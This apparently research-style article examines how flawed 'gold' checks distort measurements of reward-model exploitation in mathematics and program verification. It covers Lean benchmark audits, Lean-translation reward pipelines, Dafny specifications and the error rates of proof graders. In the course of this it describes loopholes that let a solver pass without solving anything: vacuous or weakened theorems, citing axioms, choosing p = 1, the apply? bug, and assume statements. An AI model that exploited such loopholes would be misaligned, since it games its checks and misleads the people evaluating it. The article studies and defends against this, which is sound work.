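One exercise in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, concerns a group with 312 elements. It asks for a proof that the group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p, and it is normal if it is the only one for that p. In slightly simplified Lean, the benchmark's statement and a faithful one look like this:

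```lean
-- Too weak
theorem weak (hG : card G = 312) :
  ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal

-- Faithful
theorem faithful (hG : card G = 312) :
  ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), p.Prime ∧ p ∣ 312 ∧ P.Normal
```

The first version lets the prover choose p = 1. The only subgroup whose size is a power of 1 contains just the identity element, and that subgroup is always normal. Requiring only that p divide 312 would still allow p = 1, and requiring only that p be prime would allow p = 5, which gives the same one-element subgroup. The faithful version requires a nontrivial proof. The number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, so there is exactly one, and it is therefore normal.

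A vacuous statement has hypotheses that contradict each other, so any conclusion follows. An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, included a problem about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period, but 0 is smaller than N and is a period of every word, since shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies the hypotheses, so the statement can be proved in a few lines by deriving the contradiction. Restricting the condition to positive numbers smaller than N fixes the statement.

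Either fault makes the gold accept proofs that do not solve the problem. Like a wrong answer key, the fault affects every output for that problem.

### Faults in five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks used mainly for evaluation, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Neither number gives an error rate, because many versions overlap and one statement can trigger several checks.

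Most of the findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value on every input, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 for natural numbers. The checks flag a division, for example, when they cannot prove that the divisor is non-zero. The researchers examined 55 arithmetic warnings from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems released by DeepSeek, and judged 42 of the warnings to be genuine.

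Of the 398 proven findings, 199 are axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a solver could cite it instead of proving anything. This loophole does not show that the statement is false. Another 79 findings are counterexamples, which are values that satisfy a theorem's hypotheses but not its conclusion. In FormalMath, the largest benchmark, with 5,560 problems, the checks proved 141 issues, which affect at most 2.5% of its statements. The full share of faulty statements is probably higher, since these checks cannot compare a statement's meaning with the original problem.

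The faults push scores in both directions:

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the task is missing | The statement includes an inequality but not the question of when equality holds | Inflates |
| Contradictory hypotheses | The minimal-period problem | Inflates |
| Axioms or placeholders | A solver cites the target statement as an established fact | Inflates |
| Bug in the evaluation software | In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could make an unchecked proof look successful | Inflates |
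| Missing hypothesis | A claim about the midpoints between 997 points does not require the points to be distinct, so it is false | Deflates |
| Error in the source problem | The general solution of an equation has two variables swapped | Deflates |
| Wrong type of number | Subtraction stops at zero | Either |

The `apply?` bug affected at least three proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had claimed. A missing hypothesis can be harmless. For example, the audit lists a ProofNet exercise that omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. It calls this condition essential, but the theorem also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces under the usual axioms of mathematics.

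To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered pass rates on ProofNet. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in a benchmark's total score, as α and β can in a measured exploitation rate.

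Like wrong answer keys, unprovable statements raise the measured exploitation rate of best-of-N, because best-of-N has to return an attempted proof for every problem. Researchers can find some of these statements by trying to prove their negations.

### Translating answers into Lean

Exploitation studies mostly concern solutions written in ordinary language. To use Lean as gold for these solutions, researchers have to translate each problem and its proposed answer into a formal statement, then look for a proof.

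Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, built such a pipeline and used it as a training reward in place of an answer key:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate.
2. A language model translates the problem and the candidate answer into Lean, making up to eight attempts.
3. A second model checks whether a translation matches the problem.
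4. A third model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, which the kernel checks.

If a proof succeeds, responses with the candidate answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. If no proof succeeds, responses with the candidate answer receive a small penalty, and the others receive rewards that depend on how much they agree with one another.

The Lean pipeline had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0% on the training problems. A language model acting as judge had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 96.1%. The wrong-pass share, w, was therefore 15.5% for the pipeline and 24.1% for the judge, and β, the share of correct answers rejected, was 12.0% for the pipeline and 3.9% for the judge.

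The wrong passes came mainly from translation, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. When the second model approved a translation, it was right 87.7% of the time on MATH-500, and 80.1% and 82.1% of the time on two benchmarks from outside the training data.

Chen and colleagues do not report α, but other figures from a run with Qwen2.5-7B allow an estimate. At the start, the majority answer was correct on 50.9% of problems, and the pipeline verified 53.0%. If recall was 88%, correct answers made up 44.8 points of the verified share and wrong answers 8.2, so α was 8.2/49.1, or about 17%. By step 400, the majority answer was correct on 67.9% of problems and the pipeline verified 70.7%, which implies an α of about 34% at the same recall. If recall had risen to 95% by then, α would have been about 19%.

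Translation is harder for more advanced material. FormalTCS has 143 theorems with reference translations. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, report that an automatic test found 3.5% of one system's translations and 5.6% of another's equivalent to the references. The best published result was 11.2%. These figures are probably too low, since the test cannot match two statements that each define their own types. (These researchers are not the group behind SpecBench.)

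### Why a good training result says little about the gold

The policies trained on the Lean reward did about as well as those trained on an answer key. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 35.40 with the Lean reward and 35.56 with the answer key, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.90 with both.

But much less accurate rewards also came close. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 23.95 before training, 33.98 with the language-model judge as the reward, and 32.64 when the reward was agreement with the majority answer. Majority voting therefore produced about 75% of the answer key's improvement, although it does not check whether an answer is correct.

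Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority is wrong, most wrong responses still disagree with it and correctly earn nothing. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that the effect of the errors depends on whether they share a component across the training batch. Errors that don't tend to average out during training.

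Wrong verdicts don't average out in a measurement as they can in a reward, because each one counts towards the measured rate. The near-match in scores shows that the Lean pipeline works as a reward, but a w of 15.5% would still distort a measurement of exploitation.

### Auditing the translations

Language models can look for translation errors, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 92 problems with known labels, asking them to check each problem for six types of fault. The models found 87% and 91% of the faults, but only 30% and 24% of their alarms were correct.

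FYAN uses a more structured audit. A language model divides the original problem into objects, hypotheses and claims, quoting the text for each, before it receives the Lean version. It then matches these with parts of the Lean statement. A program, not the model, assigns the grade, and the whole statement gets the grade of its worst part. If the problem assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean statement has only x > 0, then x < 1 has no match and counts as an omission.

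The researchers compared this audit with a single direct judgement by the same model on 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled unfaithful. The audit caught 87.3% of the unfaithful statements and the direct judge caught 82.0%, but the audit also rejected 39 statements labelled faithful, while the direct judge rejected 8.

The researchers then rechecked the labels and found that 56 of the 150 statements labelled faithful were unfaithful. No label changed the other way. Against the new labels, the audit caught 77.7% of the unfaithful statements and the direct judge caught 63.6%. These figures imply that about 44% of the statements the direct judge approved were unfaithful, compared with about 35% for the audit. Both shares would be lower in a collection with fewer bad translations, since about two-thirds of the statements in this one were unfaithful. The relabelling also shows that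 expert review of formal statements can miss many errors.

### Programs and their specifications

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus adds a verifier to Rust. In both, a programmer writes the conditions a program must meet, and the verifier tries to prove that the program always meets them. In Lean, a program is a function and its specification is a theorem about that function.

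The earlier task of finding the second-largest distinct number in a list shows how a specification can be too weak. A first attempt in Dafny might be:

```dafny
method SecondLargest(a: array<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires exists x, y :: x in a[..] && y in a[..] && x != y
  ensures r in a[..]
  ensures exists m :: m in a[..] && m > r
```

The `requires` line limits the inputs to lists with at least two different numbers. The `ensures` lines state that the result is in the list and that something in the list is larger. A program that returns the smallest number meets both conditions and passes. One more line fixes this by requiring all numbers larger than the result to be equal:

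```dafny
  ensures forall x, y :: x in a[..] && y in a[..] && x > r && y > r ==> x == y
```

The verifier would now reject the program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element, even if nobody had thought of an input like [5, 5, 3]. A Dafny method may not change an existing array unless its specification allows it, so the verifier would also catch the reordering of the caller's list, which the earlier tests missed.

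But the specification excludes the list [7], for which the original task asks the function to return None. The verifier ignores any error on inputs that `requires` rules out. If no input could satisfy the `requires` line, every program would pass, as with the vacuous theorem. A policy that writes its own annotations could also add an `assume` statement, which the verifier accepts without proof, so the evaluation has to forbid them.

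Researchers can measure how weak a specification is by running wrong programs and counting how often their outputs satisfy its conditions. For example, on [9, 4, 1], the program that returns the smallest number gives 1, but the correct answer is 4. The specification allows both answers, so no proof is needed to show that it is too weak.

Specification errors are a familiar problem in industrial verification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite work in which such errors accounted for a substantial fraction of the issues found during proof attempts. They also note that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had to revise its specification many times to match the intended behaviour. The 2.5% ceiling on proven faults in FormalMath does not indicate the rate of faults in program specifications, because the typical mistakes are different.

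Program verifiers also reject correct programs. To prove something about a loop, they usually need an invariant, which is a condition that holds on every pass. A correct program fails verification if its invariant is missing or too weak. Generated tests avoid this problem and take less work, but they check only some inputs.

### Answers that nobody managed to prove

A failed proof search does not show that an answer is wrong, because the translation into formal language may have failed or the prover may have stopped too early. In Chen and colleagues' pipeline, recall was about 30% with one proof attempt and nearly 90% with 16, while precision stayed at about 85%.

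If unproved answers count as wrong, the number of proof attempts can greatly change the measured error rate. At the start of the Qwen2.5-7B run, 49.1% of the majority answers were wrong. With 16 attempts, the pipeline left 47.0% unproved, which was close to the true rate only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. With one attempt, it would have left about 82% unproved.

The share of unproved answers that are correct also rises as a policy improves. If recall stayed at 88%, this share was about 13% at the start of that run and 28% at step 400.

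Unproved answers are more common on hard problems. The translator produced valid Lean for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, but only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for a verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

In the invented example below, a reward model has selected 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The researchers try to prove each answer and, if that fails, to disprove it. They reach a verdict on 95% of outputs for easy problems and 50% for hard ones.

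| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and proved | 513 | 130 | 643 |
| Wrong and disproved | 57 | 70 | 127 |
| Correct but undecided | 27 | 130 | 157 |
| Wrong but undecided | 3 | 70 | 73 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The true exploitation rate is 20%. Counting every unproved answer as wrong gives an estimate of 35.7%. Leaving out the undecided cases gives 127 of 770, or 16.5%, which is too low because the remaining outputs come mostly from easy problems. If the researchers never tried to disprove any answers, leaving out the unproved cases would give 0%, whatever the reward model did.

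Reporting both extremes puts the true rate between 12.7% and 35.7%, assuming the translations are faithful. Researchers can get a single estimate by calculating the rate separately for easy and hard problems, which gives 10% and 35%, and weighting the two by the number of outputs. The result, 20%, matches the true rate here only because correct and wrong answers to equally difficult problems were equally likely to get a verdict. Reading a random sample of the 230 undecided outputs does not require that assumption, and a sample of 60 would give an estimate of 20%, give or take about 3 points.

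### Grading informal proofs

People or language models can read a proof instead of translating it into a formal language. *Proof-RM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that grading one olympiad-level question takes experts hours and costs hundreds of dollars. Model graders are much cheaper but make many mistakes.

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models misjudge proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training judged 888 proofs written by language models, and the researchers compared other models' verdicts with the experts'. The last two columns below apply the resulting error rates to a pool of outputs in which 20% or 50% of the proofs are invalid.

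| Grader | α | β | Measured rate if e = 20% | Measured rate if e = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 32% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 32% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 15% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 10% | 21% |

Two studies of the same reward model could report exploitation rates of 10% and 32% because they used different graders. The graders' error rates are probably higher here than on ordinary proofs, because the researchers kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts varied and removed easy ones. The graders gave poor reasons for some correct verdicts. When Kong and colleagues also assessed the explanation and the location of the error, the average share of invalid proofs that the models handled correctly fell by 12.3 percentage points.

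The team trained its own verifier on expert labels and accepted a proof only if all eight of the verifier's passes accepted it. This lowers α but raises β. If each pass independently accepted 50% of invalid proofs and 95% of valid ones, all eight would accept 0.4% of invalid proofs and 66% of valid ones. Real passes share errors, so both figures would be higher.

Researchers can also train a reward model on graders' labels. To label 20,904 proofs, Yang and colleagues collected five verdicts from three language models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They then compared samples from each source with human judgements and discarded sources with less than 90% agreement in the final round. Up to about a tenth of the remaining labels could therefore be wrong, and the dataset excludes the proofs on which the verdicts differed.

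Some datasets avoid grading proofs by turning proof problems into questions with short answers, but this makes guessing possible again. In a test by Yang and colleagues, an undergraduate with modest competition experience answered 84% of one such dataset correctly without writing proofs, with a limit of one minute per question. On two others, the student got 70% with five minutes per question and 40% with 15 minutes per question.

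*LeanPRM* (2026) labels an informal proof correct only if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the informal steps match the formal ones. The Lean kernel rejects invalid formal steps, so whether an incorrect informal proof passes depends on the reviewer. But a valid proof that nobody manages to translate into Lean cannot earn the label, so the proofs labelled correct will tend to be easy to formalise.
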